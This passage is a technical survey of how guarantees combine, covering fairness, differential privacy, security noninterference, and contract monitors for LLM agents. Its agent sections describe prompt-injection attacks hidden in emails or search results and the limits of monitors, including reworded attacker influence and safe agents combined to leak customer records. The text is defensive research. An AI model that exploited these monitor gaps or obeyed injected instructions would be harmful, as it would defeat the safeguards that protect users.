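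Other recent work changes the scoring formula before anyone is scored. *Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-$k$ Selection* (2025) looks for a small change in the weights, such as from equal weights on two measures to 0.6 and 0.4, that gives a protected group its proportional share of places. This is done in advance partly because changing the criteria once scores are known may invite a legal challenge. *Generalizing Fair Top-$k$ Selection* (2026) points out that a change that satisfies the constraint for gender may still fail the one for race, and that tie-breaking can change how many people from a group get in. These methods all aim at group fairness, so they do not protect individual pairs of similar people as the earlier constructions do.

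To optimise two competing classifiers together, a designer would need both metrics, both objectives and the tie-breaking rule. Separate companies can rarely coordinate closely enough to share these. An advertising platform without this information can still use RandomizeThenClassify if it accepts empty slots and lost revenue. Otherwise, it can only test and certify the whole system as it stands, and it must repeat the test whenever an advertiser changes its bids.

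## Deciding whether a guarantee can be combined at all

Differential privacy and individual fairness both limit how much the output probabilities can differ between two similar inputs. In both cases, the limits for separate components add up to a limit for the combined system, and the proofs are much alike. A data holder can plan for the total privacy loss, but staying within the combined fairness limit does not make a system fair. Two advertisers that are each fair can together treat equally qualified users unequally.

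### A limit on combined unfairness

Suppose that $k$ classifiers judge the same people and make their random choices independently. Classifier $M_i$ is fair for the metric $d_i$, so the total variation distance between its outputs for two people $u$ and $v$ is at most $d_i(u,v)$. To compare the full lists of outputs for $u$ and $v$, replace one classifier's output at a time. With two classifiers, the steps are

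$$(M_1(u),M_2(u))\;\to\;(M_1(v),M_2(u))\;\to\;(M_1(v),M_2(v)).$$

Each step changes one independent output and leaves the other alone, so the joint distribution moves by exactly the distance for that one classifier. The whole move cannot exceed the sum of its steps, which gives

$$D_{\mathrm{tv}}\big(M(u),M(v)\big)\;\le\;d_1(u,v)+\dots+d_k(u,v).$$

If the definition uses logarithms of probability ratios instead, the probabilities multiply and the logarithms add, as in basic composition.

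The final decision is usually a function of the outputs, such as "at least one offer". Dwork and colleagues noted in *Fairness Through Awareness* that post-processing cannot widen the gap under either measure. For total variation, this is because any event about the final decision is also an event about the list of outputs. The sum therefore limits the gap in any result calculated from the outputs alone.

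The difference between Ruth's and Carla's chances of seeing the job ad stays within this limit. The household advertiser bids for them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.1, a gap of 0.5, and the job advertiser treats them alike, so the gaps sum to 0.5, which is the limit. When the household ad wins ties, their chances of seeing the job ad differ by 0.40. The system is still unfair because the job metric permits no gap, and the women's different shopping habits don't justify raising that allowance to 0.5. A privacy budget, however, can be chosen by the data holder, who may plan two releases with an epsilon of 0.5 each and decide in advance to allow a total of 1.

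Dwork and Ilvento allow tie-breaking rules that also depend on the user, and the limit does not cover these. Suppose both advertisers always bid for both women, so the sum is zero. A platform that gives Carla's slot to the job ad and Ruth's to the household ad still creates a gap of 1. An auditor has to treat such a rule as another component with its own distance.

A designer can also start with the gap permitted in the combined outcome and divide it among the colleges. If ten colleges each keep two students' chances of an offer within 0.01 of each other, the students' chances of any combined outcome, whether one offer or several, differ by at most 0.1. But each college must then treat the students almost identically, and the method does not help Ruth and Carla, whose permitted gap of zero cannot be divided.

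Dwork and Ilvento contrast fairness with DP differently. DP has a single privacy loss that grows on average with each release, while the fairness loss may rise or fall "in idiosyncratic ways", depending on how many decisions there are and how they combine. A system may also have a separate fairness budget for each task, and an increase that is acceptable for one task may be disastrous for another.

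Part of the irregularity comes from looking at a single outcome. For the two students whose chances at every college are 0.3 and 0.2, the gap in their chances of at least one offer widens and then narrows as they apply to more colleges. The distance between their full lists of decisions keeps growing, from 0.10 with one college to about 0.30 with ten, where it equals the gap in their chances of at least three offers (0.62 and 0.32). DP limits the distance between full lists because an observer may use any part of the output, while a fairness test usually concerns one chosen result.

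### Fairness measured by ratios

Mossé studied a version of individual fairness that limits the ratio of two people's chances instead of the difference. A classifier $C$ satisfies it if, for all $u$ and $v$,

$$\Pr[C(u)=1]\;\le\;e^{d(u,v)}\,\Pr[C(v)=1].$$

For independent classifiers with metrics $d_1,\dots,d_k$, he proves that the combined decision is fair for the sum of the metrics when a person needs every approval (AND), and for the largest metric when one approval is enough (OR). In both cases, no smaller metric works in general.

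The AND rule follows from multiplying the inequalities. For OR with two classifiers, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be $u$'s chances, and let $r$ be the larger of the two permitted ratios. Then $v$'s chances are at least $p_1/r$ and $p_2/r$, so her chance of at least one approval is at least

$$\frac{p_1}{r}+\frac{p_2}{r}-\frac{p_1p_2}{r^2}\;\ge\;\frac{p_1+p_2-p_1p_2}{r},$$

and the right-hand side is $u$'s chance of at least one approval, divided by $r$.

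The two students with chances of 0.3 and 0.2 have a ratio of 1.5 at each college, or a distance of $\ln 1.5\approx 0.41$:

| Outcome | Stronger student | Weaker student | Ratio | Limit on the ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One given approval | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.10 |
| Both of two | 0.09 | 0.04 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.05 |
| At least one of two | 0.51 | 0.36 | 1.42 | 1.50 | 0.15 |
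| At least one of ten | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.09 | 1.50 | 0.08 |

If the colleges decide independently, an auditor can therefore use their separate certificates to certify "at least one offer", however many colleges there are. But the limit for "both approvals" grows, so two committees that are each fair may together violate a metric that permits a final ratio of only 1.5.

Ratios also help with group fairness. Mossé compares groups by the geometric mean of their members' chances, which is the $n$th root of the product of all $n$ members' chances. When two independent stages judge everyone, a group's geometric mean for passing both is the product of its geometric means for each stage. Groups with equal geometric means at each stage therefore have equal geometric means for passing both. Ordinary averages don't guarantee this, because the average chance of passing both also depends on the covariance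 between members' chances at the two stages. However, one member with no chance of passing makes the whole group's geometric mean zero.

The theorem assumes independence, and its conclusion can fail without it. In the earlier example, ten colleges share one score for one of two equally qualified students but not for the other. One student is then 3.2 times as likely as the other to get at least one offer, whereas the theorem would require their chances to be equal.

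Mossé's definition also does not limit the ratio between people's rejection probabilities. Acceptance probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90 have a ratio of only 1.1, but the second person is ten times as likely to be rejected. An auditor who cares about rejections can put the same kind of limit on their probabilities. Such limits on the parts carry over to an AND, although Mossé writes in a footnote that they do not. Someone who needs two approvals fails if at least one committee rejects her, so the OR rule applies to the rejections. If two committees decide independently, and each rejects one applicant with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.1, the applicants fail with probabilities 0.36 and 0.19, and the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.9.

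Competition can still violate a task's own metric. The job ad needs both a bid and a free slot. The household advertiser leaves the slot free with probability 0.4 for Ruth and 0.9 for Carla, a ratio of 2.25, and their chances of seeing the job ad have the same ratio. The AND rule gives exactly this ratio, but the job metric permits only a ratio of 1. A certificate for the household advertiser's bids would not supply the right input to the rule, because it would cover the ratio of the bid probabilities, which is 6, and the rule needs the ratio of the probabilities that the slot is free.

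### A group definition modelled on privacy

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, carried the form of DP over to groups. Their definition, differential fairness, compares groups formed by combinations of protected attributes, such as Black women. A classifier $M$ satisfies it with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for every outcome $y$, every two groups $s$ and $s'$, and every population $\theta$ in a stated set,

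$$e^{-\varepsilon}\;\le\;\frac{\Pr[M(x)=y\mid s,\theta]}{\Pr[M(x)=y\mid s',\theta]}\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}.$$

The US guideline's threshold of 0.8 for relative selection rates corresponds to an epsilon of about 0.22, though the guideline applies only to the favourable outcome.

Merging groups cannot increase this epsilon, because the rate for all women is an average of the rates for smaller groups of women. In an admissions example from Foulds and colleagues, epsilon is 1.51 for race and gender together, 0.87 for race alone and 0.23 for gender alone. An auditor who has checked the smallest groups therefore does not need to check the larger ones.

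Foulds and colleagues give no composition theorem for merging decisions, and the sum of the separate epsilons does not bound the epsilon of the merged decision. In the earlier hiring example, the test and the interview each have an epsilon of zero when everyone takes them, but twice as many people in one group as in the other pass both, so the whole process has an epsilon of $\ln 2\approx 0.69$.

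Even if every department of a university satisfies the definition with some epsilon, the university as a whole may not satisfy it with the same epsilon. Suppose one department admits 80% of both its male and its female applicants, and another admits 20% of both, so each has an epsilon of zero. If 80% of men apply to the first and 80% of women to the second, the university admits 68% of men and 32% of women. Foulds and colleagues state that the guarantee always carries over to the university, but their proof works only if both groups apply to the departments in the same proportions.

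Applying a cut-off to predicted probabilities can also undo some of the protection. Foulds and colleagues trained a classifier on census data. Its epsilon was 0.43 when calculated from its predicted probabilities and 1.60 when calculated from its yes-or-no predictions. The lower figure applies to a system that draws each decision at random from the predicted probabilities, so it does not cover an employer who uses a cut-off.

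DP fixes the dataset and takes probabilities only over the algorithm's random choices, whereas differential fairness also averages over the people in each group. Even a rule with no randomness can therefore satisfy differential fairness, and two stages may have equal averages but select different people.

Differential fairness is a special case of Pufferfish privacy, a framework that protects chosen secrets from observers whose prior beliefs belong to a stated set. In the fairness version, the secrets are people's protected attributes. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, show how badly such guarantees can combine. One of their examples concerns a database of secret bits, each set by a fair coin flip. With three bits, it works as follows:

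1. On half of its runs, chosen at random, the algorithm reveals whether the second and third bits each match the first. This leaves two opposite possibilities, such as 011 and 100, so each bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.
2. On the other runs, it reveals whether the number of 1s is odd or even. This too leaves each bit equally likely to be 0 or 1.
3. An observer who has seen both kinds of output knows all three bits, because only one of the two opposite possibilities has the right number of 1s.

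A single run has a Pufferfish epsilon of zero, but it takes only three runs on average to reveal everything. Each run makes a fresh random choice, so the cause is not a shared random bit, unlike in the earlier privacy example.

Bai and colleagues prove that Pufferfish epsilons can add up and survive post-processing only if the algorithms also satisfy inequalities like those of DP, which compare one specific dataset with another. Their proof covers guarantees without a delta, and they conjecture that similar results hold with one. *Differential privacy from axioms* (2025) starts from a more general position and proves a related result, that any privacy measure that meets four conditions implies DP. One of the conditions is that the total loss grows more slowly than the number of releases. Bai and colleagues point out that this result concerns independent records and that DP with a delta of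 zero does not itself meet the conditions.

The Pufferfish condition can be applied to hiring by treating an applicant as the dataset and her group as the secret. It then requires everyone in one group to have at least one counterpart in the other whom every stage treats almost the same way. The hiring example fails because the second group includes people who pass the test but fail the interview, and the first group has none. A group guarantee whose epsilons add up would therefore need to include something close to individual fairness.

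### Five questions for any guarantee

A certifier who meets an unfamiliar guarantee can start with five questions. The answers for the four guarantees discussed most so far are:

| Question | Differential privacy | k-anonymity | Individual fairness | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a rule for combining the parameters? | Yes, epsilons and deltas add, and tighter rules exist | No | Yes for independent decisions: the metrics add | Only with extra facts, such as pass rates among those who reached each stage |
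| Does the guarantee hold in every context? | Yes, for any data and any outside knowledge | No, another table can defeat it | For every pair judged, but not for every order of arrival or set of competitors | No, only for the population tested |
| Is there one common unit of loss? | Yes, once all parts protect the same unit | No, $k$ counts matching records, not what an observer learns | Only within one task | Only if all stages define "qualified" alike |
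| May the total grow? | Yes, up to a budget | There is no total to track | Only as far as the task's metric permits | Not under exact parity; a tolerance leaves some room |
| Do the parts interfere? | No, if their random choices are independent | No, but an observer can compare the tables | Often, through competition or limited places | Often, because each stage changes who reaches the next |

A useful combination rule needs only the information on the certificates. Fioretto and colleagues explain that the rule for DP follows from the definition of DP and holds for every algorithm that satisfies that definition, so it meets this standard. The certifier must still check how the rule is applied. For example, a privacy filter that uses exact loss distributions is safe for every budget only if the permitted queries can be ranked by how revealing they are.

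Other rules need more information than the components' separate certificates provide. *OxEnsemble* (2025) gives conditions under which fairness carries over from the models in an ensemble to the ensemble. One requirement is competence, which roughly means that the ensemble is confidently right more often than confidently wrong on the relevant subsets of the data. An auditor has to run the models together to check this.

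The question about context catches guarantees that hold only on average. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) examines systems in which a classifier decides some cases and hands the rest to a human expert. It constructs a fair classifier and a fair expert for whom every handover rule with better than 50% accuracy is unfair. The underlying problem is easy to reproduce. Suppose two groups each have 50 qualified people with simple files and 50 with complex ones:

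| Who is approved | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | The 50 simple files | The 50 complex files |
| Expert alone | The 50 complex files | The 50 simple files |
| Classifier decides simple files, expert decides complex ones | All 100 | Nobody |

Each decision-maker alone approves half of both groups. Neither certificate covers the subset of files that each one actually decides.

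Fairness guarantees can also fail to combine over time. *Fairness Shields* (2024) describes cases in which group rates are nearly equal in each of two periods but far apart overall. In one such case, an organisation first accepts 1 of 40 people from group A and 1 of 60 from group B. It then accepts 59 of 60 from A and 39 of 40 from B. The gap is only 0.8 percentage points in each period, so an auditor who checks each period separately would miss that the organisation has accepted 60% of group A and 40% of group B overall.

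A guarantee that covers more populations is easier to reuse. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) offers guarantees that hold across a range of group mixes, so the developer need not know the exact mix where the system will run. However, an earlier stage can change which members of each group remain, as well as how many.

Interference between components is hardest to detect by examining one component alone. *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz, 2025) studies competing firms whose classifiers each satisfy a requirement such as equal opportunity. The overall outcome can still be unfair, to a degree that depends on how correlated the classifiers are and how much their data overlap. The paper also shows that making a biased classifier individually fairer can make the overall outcome less fair, so a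 regulator who pushes each firm towards parity could make matters worse.

### Totals too large to mean anything

A sceptic could object that DP does well on these questions only because its guarantee is allowed to weaken until nothing is left. Dwork and Ilvento acknowledge that the actual loss can be as large as the sum of the epsilons. If an observer starts with an even chance that Alice is in the data, a total epsilon of 1 lets the observer become at most 73% sure that she is, and a total of 5 allows 99.3%. The total of 1,460 for a year of Apple's daily emoji reports is a correct limit, but it protects nobody. The sum for fairness can also grow until it excludes nothing. For the two students it reaches 1 after ten colleges, and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

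A rule for adding losses is not enough. A certifier also has to compare the total loss with the largest loss that would still give people meaningful protection, and refuse the certificate if the total is higher.

Differential privacy weakens gradually as releases are combined. Across two releases with an epsilon of 0.1 each, including one person's data can make any combined output at most 22% more likely, whereas two k-anonymous tables can together reveal a patient's diagnosis. If the total epsilon is too high, the data holder can add more noise before publishing anything.

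## Writing component guarantees with explicit assumptions

Computer security researchers faced the composition problem in the 1980s, two decades before differential privacy. They found that a component can be secure alone but insecure when combined with another. Later work in security, cryptography and engineering included this dependence on other components in the guarantee.

### Secure components that leak together

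Noninterference requires that secret inputs not affect public outputs. In a system that handles both classified and public messages, someone who sees only the public ones should learn nothing about the classified ones. McCullough showed in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) that two components can each meet a requirement of this kind and still leak a secret when connected.

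For example, suppose component A receives a secret bit $x$ from a user. Components A and B each flip a coin, getting bits $a$ and $b$ respectively, and send each other the results over a private channel. A then publicly announces whether $x+a+b$ is odd or even, and B announces whether $a+b$ is odd or even.

Each component is secure alone, because its own coin flip makes "odd" and "even" equally likely whatever secret bits it receives. Once the components are connected, the two announcements match if $x=0$ and differ if $x=1$, so anyone who hears both learns the user's secret. The sum $a+b$ hides $x$ in A's announcement, but B's announcement reveals that sum.

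The leak depends on the loop between the components. If B sends its bit somewhere else, A announces $x+a$ and B announces $a+b$, and $x$ stays hidden because $b$ is unknown. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proves McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition without feedback, and gives a method of composition that preserves it when there is feedback.

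McCullough's solution was a stronger requirement called restrictiveness. Roughly, a secret input must not change which public outputs can follow, no matter when it arrives. Component A fails this test, because a secret bit that arrives after its coin flip changes the announcement. Connecting restrictive systems always produces a restrictive system, according to McCullough's *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990).

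Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, later distinguished properties of single runs from properties of sets of runs. An auditor can check the rule "never spend more than €2,000" on each run separately. A component that obeys such a rule for all inputs also obeys it inside a larger system, because its part of any combined run is one of its own possible runs.

Noninterference requires comparing runs. Suppose $x=1$, A announces "odd" and B announces "even". These announcements would be harmless if they could also have occurred with $x=0$, but the connection between A and B rules that out. Removing possible runs can therefore destroy the guarantee even when every remaining run was already allowed. The Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* points out that developers can make a secure system insecure this way while refining its design. For example, if a developer replaces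 A's coin flip with a constant 0, A's announcement depends entirely on its secret inputs.

DP also compares runs on neighbouring datasets, and individual fairness compares runs on similar people, so an auditor cannot establish either by examining each run separately.

### Comparison with an ideal system

Cryptographers need guarantees that hold while unknown protocols run on the same network. Ran Canetti's universal composability framework, published in 2001, provides them by comparing a real protocol with an ideal system. In the ideal system, participants give their inputs to a perfectly trustworthy party, which returns only the agreed results. In a sealed-bid auction, this party would hold all the bids until the deadline and then announce the winner.

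A program called the environment makes this comparison, and it represents everything else that might be running. It chooses the participants' inputs, receives their outputs and exchanges messages with the attacker throughout. A protocol passes if, for every attacker on the real protocol, there is a simulator that interacts only with the ideal system and makes the two systems practically indistinguishable to the environment.

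Suppose a larger protocol $\pi$ uses an ideal system $F$, and a real protocol $\rho$ passes the comparison with $F$. The composition theorem states that $\pi$ using $\rho$ is then as secure as $\pi$ using $F$. The main idea of the proof is that if some environment could tell the two versions of $\pi$ apart, a new environment could run $\pi$ internally and use the result to tell $\rho$ from $F$. This cannot happen, because $\rho$ passed the comparison against every environment.

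Some tasks are impossible under this definition without help, including commitment, the digital counterpart of putting a bid in a sealed envelope. Canetti and Marc Fischlin proved in 2001 that two parties cannot achieve it by exchanging messages alone. The simulator has to work out what the attacker's bid is in order to pass it to the ideal system. If it could do this without a special advantage, a dishonest recipient could run the same program and learn the other party's bid early.

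A trusted setup, such as a random string that all participants receive from a trusted source, can supply the advantage. In the proof, the simulator generates this string itself and keeps a secret about it that no real participant has. A certifier must then ask who generated the real string. The certifier must also ask whether other protocols use it, because the basic theorem does not cover a shared setup.

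The theorem also preserves any flaw in the ideal system. If the trustworthy party would report 416 insurance claims one day and 417 the next, a perfectly secure protocol for computing those counts still exposes the new employee.

### Assumptions, guarantees and circles

An assume-guarantee contract states what a component needs from its surroundings and what it does in return. In the definition used by Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, the assumption $A$ and the guarantee $G$ are sets of behaviours. A component with possible behaviours $M$ satisfies the contract if

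$$M\subseteq G\cup\overline{A},$$

where $\overline{A}$ contains the behaviours that violate the assumption. The component must therefore meet its guarantee whenever the assumption holds, and may do anything when it does not.

Suppose a company combines a policy service, which sets refund limits, with an agent that issues refunds:

1. The builder of the policy service assumes that customer records are correct and guarantees that every limit is valid.
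2. The builder of the agent assumes that the limits it receives are valid and guarantees that no customer receives more than the company's policy allows.
3. Whoever assembles the system checks that the service's guarantee implies the agent's assumption. Engineers say that the guarantee discharges the assumption.
4. The combined system then keeps refunds within policy, assuming only that customer records are correct.

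No component discharges that last assumption, so the company has to check the records itself or accept the risk.

This reasoning can fail when it is circular. Suppose a seller's agent guarantees to ship the goods eventually if the buyer eventually pays, and the buyer's agent guarantees to pay eventually if the seller eventually ships. Each guarantee seems to discharge the other agent's assumption. But if both agents wait forever, both assumptions are false, so both contracts hold even though the buyer never pays and the seller never ships.

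Components can safely rely on each other's guarantees if each guarantee depends only on what happened earlier. Suppose two agents edit a ledger that starts without errors. Each guarantees that it will add no error at any given step if the other has added none before that step. Neither agent can be the first to add an error, so the ledger stays free of errors.

This argument relies on every violation having a first moment, so it works for safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, but not for liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. McLean notes in *A general theory of composition for a class of "possibilistic" properties* (1996) that noninterference is neither a safety property nor a liveness property.

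### Contracts over an agent's tool calls

Xiao and colleagues apply contracts to language-model agents in a system called ContrAgent. It translates each contract into a monitor, a small state machine that reads the agent's tool calls one at a time. One contract requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to \$42. If the agent has approval but proposes a \$50 refund, the monitor blocks the call before any money moves and returns the reason to the agent. The monitor uses no language model. It reports a broken assumption separately from a broken guarantee.

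Xiao and colleagues prove that, for a safety rule whose assumption holds, live monitoring finds a violation if and only if an audit of the complete record would find one. The proof applies to an ideal monitor, but their software uses a faster method that raises no false alarms and can report some violations late.

They tested the system on SOPBench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with 40 tasks in each of seven domains. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025.

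| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the safety score for rules in the prompt fell from 94% to 45%, while the score for contracts stayed at 98%. The contracts could not make up for the weaker model's lack of skill, and the share of permitted tasks completed fell from 90% to 68%.

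The contracts did less well on existing records, where they caught about 75% of the 5,435 runs that SOPBench counts as unsafe. Giving the monitor perfect information about its most influential input, whether the forbidden action had succeeded, raised the figure by only 0.3 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues therefore attribute the misses to rules that the contracts do not cover. An agent certified to have broken no contract may thus still have done something unsafe.

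The contracts were also tested by replaying recorded prompt-injection attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in material such as emails or search results. Across 22 models, the contracts reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious tool call for the monitor to block.

The monitor treats a value, such as an email address, as untrusted if it appeared in a tool's output and the user did not mention it. It does not detect information that the model has reworded. Detecting all influence from the attacker's text would require comparing the agent's behaviour in runs with and without that text, and the monitor observes only one run.

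Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for the system. The tests cover contracts for individual agents, and Xiao and colleagues leave the composition of contracts across several agents to future work.

### A proof before every action

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) require the agent to supply a mathematical proof before each tool call that the call will keep to the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

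In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. It may commit at most €2,000, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. Let $C$ be the set of states that satisfy these clauses, $v$ what the agent can see, and $D(i,s,s')$ a model that lists every state $s'$ that might arise during a call with input $i$ from state $s$. The agent must prove that

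$$\mathrm{View}(s)=v,\quad s\in C,\quad D(i,s,s')\quad\text{together imply}\quad s'\in C$$

for all active states $s$ and all $s'$. It must also prove that the model covers the call at all. If the agent has already committed €900, it cannot book a hotel with a price cap of €1,200, because the total could reach €2,100.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold throughout the contract for any agent, even a hostile one. The proof is similar to the one in the ledger example: the contract starts in a permitted state, and no approved call can take it out of the permitted set. They checked their proofs in Lean 4, a system for computer-verified mathematics.

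A further theorem covers contracts that engineers build from modules, such as one for payments and one for bookings. Each module has its own proofs that the models cover what the tools do and that its records match the world. These proofs carry over to the combined system if running the modules together causes no effect that a module's own description excludes. For example, a merchant may charge for an earlier payment while a booking is in progress, so the payment module has to allow for charges while it is idle. Whoever combines the modules must check that they meet this condition, because testing each module separately cannot establish it.

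Limits that span several modules need their own argument. If two payment modules keep their spending below $b_1$ and $b_2$ respectively, the whole system stays within a budget $B$ provided that $b_1+b_2\le B$. The spending limits add in the same way as epsilons in differential privacy.

The guarantee for the real world rests on assumptions that the proof checker cannot test:

| Assumption | How it could fail in the travel example |
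|---|---|
| The tool models cover everything that can happen during a call | A hotel charges a fee above the agreed cap |
| The records describe the world correctly | A booking still counts as held after the hotel has cancelled it |
| The clauses express what the parties want | The flight and hotel bookings satisfy every clause but are for different dates |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has separate access to the family's email account |
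| The Airlock and its proof checker work as specified | Someone changes a call's input after the Airlock has checked the proof |

Judgements of quality are another weak point, because a language model with a fixed prompt rates the hotels and a hotel could write its description to win a high rating. Ciliberto and colleagues did not test how often agents can find the required proofs in time or how much useful work they would complete. They developed the method for one agent under one contract.

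### Adding up failure probabilities

Many guarantees hold only with some probability. If a system needs all ten of its parts to work, and each part fails 1% of the time, the chance that any part fails is at most 10%. This limit, called the union bound, holds however the failures are related. The actual chance is 9.6% if the parts fail independently and 1% if they always fail together. The deltas in differential privacy add up in a similar way.

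For redundant checks, where a harmful action gets through only if every check misses it, shared failures make matters worse. With two checks,

$$\Pr[\text{both miss}]=\Pr[\text{first misses}]\times\Pr[\text{second misses}\mid\text{first missed}].$$

If two checks each miss 5% of harmful actions, together they miss 0.25% if their errors are independent and 5% if they miss the same cases. If the second check misses 40% of what the first one missed, together they miss 2%. A certifier therefore has to test the second check on the cases that got past the first. Two checks that use the same language model are especially likely to miss the same cases.

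Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent...*, combine contracts with such probabilities. They argue that an agent needs three separate layers of checks because the relevant information arrives at three different times. Their example is a care-home robot that has to visit several residents:

- Before the robot observes anything, the user layer checks its plan against the caregiver's authority and the home's rules, such as no visits during rest periods.
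- Once the sensors have read the surroundings, the operational layer checks that conditions are within those for which the robot is certified. It blocks a visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way.
- While the robot moves, the functional layer limits its speed and force, and stops it if a resident steps into the corridor.

Each layer guarantees what the next layer assumes. Bensalem and colleagues prove that a design with fewer than three stages must either violate one of their three requirements or contain the missing stage in a hidden form. It is hard to dispute the part of their argument that says checking a plan alone is not enough, because the same plan can be safe in one room and unsafe in another. The need for three stages depends more on the chosen requirements, one of which concerns physical motion and has no obvious counterpart for an agent that only answers email.

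One example assumes that the three layers succeed with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, loosely based on published results for similar components. The failure probabilities add up to 0.23, so all three layers succeed with probability at least 0.77. If the operational layer's success probability drops from 0.90 to 0.75, the bound falls to 0.62, and raising the other two to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.73.

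Another of their formulas is wrong. It is meant to give a tighter lower bound by adding the probability that each pair of layers fails together, which they set at 0.02 per pair. The result is 0.830, which cannot be a lower bound because their exact calculation from the same figures gives 0.826. Adding all three of these probabilities gives an upper bound, and adding only two gives a valid lower bound of 0.81.

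Bensalem and colleagues report no experiments, and their probabilities would be hard to measure. Each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps, so statistical methods for independent samples do not apply. Replacing the language model would also require new estimates for the layers. The architecture covers a single agent and does not check messages from other agents. Together, these messages can lead the agent to a false belief even if none of them is openly malicious.

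## Checking agents for harmful combinations of tools and information

Suppose one agent can read a company's customer records but cannot contact anyone outside, and another can email anyone but has nothing confidential to send. Each is safe alone, but if the first passes its results to the second, customer records can leave the company. Separate contracts on the two agents' tool calls may not prevent this, since each agent does only what its own contract permits. A certifier has to check what the agents can do with their combined tools and what someone could learn from their combined answers.

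### Tools that are harmful only together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a system by its capabilities, such as tools, models and services, and by rules for how some capabilities lead to others. A rule $(S,T)$ means that a system with every capability in the set $S$ also gains those in $T$. The closure of a set $A$, written $\mathrm{cl}(A)$, is all the capabilities the system can reach from $A$ by applying the rules repeatedly. $A$ is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

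The smallest example of a failure has three capabilities and one rule. Let $u_1$ be reading customer records, $u_2$ sending email outside the company, and $f$ the forbidden result, sending customer records outside. The rule is that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together give $f$. Then

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\})=\{u_1\},\qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\})=\{u_2\},\qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\})=\{u_1,u_2,f\}.$$

Each agent is safe alone because it lacks one prerequisite, but the two are unsafe together. This example is the whole proof of Spera's main theorem, that two safe sets of capabilities can form an unsafe one. Someone may also deliberately combine several safe models to do harm that none of them would do alone.

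Checking each agent separately is enough if every rule has only one prerequisite. Any forbidden capability that the pair can reach then traces back through a chain of rules to a single tool, and the agent that holds this tool could have reached the capability alone. A certifier can therefore concentrate on rules that need several capabilities at once.

### Calculating what a team can reach

Spera's algorithm for the closure is simple:

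1. Give each rule a counter equal to its number of prerequisites.
2. Take the available capabilities one at a time, and subtract 1 from the counter of every rule that needs the one in hand.
3. When a counter reaches zero, add that rule's results to the available capabilities.
4. Stop when there are no capabilities left to process.

The running time grows in proportion to the total size of the rules, so the method works for large systems. Spera illustrates the method with a trip to Paris that involves 12 capabilities and eight rules. An agent that can interpret the traveller's request can also search for flights and hotels and check visa requirements, but it can do nothing else. An agent that has only the traveller's profile gains no other capabilities. Comparing prices requires the profile and both searches, so together the two agents can reach all 12 capabilities, including booking a flight.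 If the company forbade automatic bookings, each agent would pass a check on its own, but the pair would fail.

Spera proposes that a company calculate its minimal unsafe sets in advance. These are sets of capabilities that can reach something forbidden but become safe if any one capability is removed. A team of agents is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities include one of these sets, so the company could check each new team against the list of sets.

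Testing whether a given set of tools is minimally unsafe is easy. One closure calculation shows whether the set is unsafe, and one more for each member shows whether removing that member makes it safe, so a set of 20 tools takes 21 calculations. The paper, however, states that this problem is coNP-complete, which would place it among problems with no known fast solution. The difficulty is the number of minimal unsafe sets. If a harmful result needs 30 steps and either of two tools can perform each step, 60 tools produce more than a billion such sets.

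A certifier can check a particular team with a single closure calculation on all its tools, without using the list. If the team is unsafe, the certifier can go through the tools one by one, discarding each tool whose removal leaves the rest unsafe. The remaining tools form one minimal unsafe set, and separating any of them from the others breaks that combination.

Spera's theorem that capabilities have diminishing returns is also wrong. Diminishing returns would mean that a new capability never adds more to a larger system than to a smaller one. In the three-capability example, $u_2$ adds only itself to an empty system, but adds both itself and $f$ to a system that already has $u_1$. The paper's guarantee for a quick method of choosing new capabilities depends on this theorem, so the guarantee has no valid proof.

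### How far the tool check can be trusted

Spera examined 900 sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained at least one step with joint prerequisites (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). An automatic rule identified the joint prerequisites in ToolBench, and two people who labelled a 10% sample largely agreed with each other. The same team processed both benchmarks, and a planned replication on two more was still pending. The result suggests that joint prerequisites are common, but it does not measure danger, because it also counts harmless steps, such as a booking that needs both a price and a visa check.

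The calculation is reliable only if its rules are accurate. *ACaM* (2026) works out what an agent can do from its tools' code, because the tools' descriptions may be incomplete or false. A tool described as only reporting the weather, for instance, may contain dangerous code. Spera's model also cannot represent a capability that prevents harm. Under its rules, removing any part of a safe system leaves it safe, but removing a human approval step could make it unsafe.

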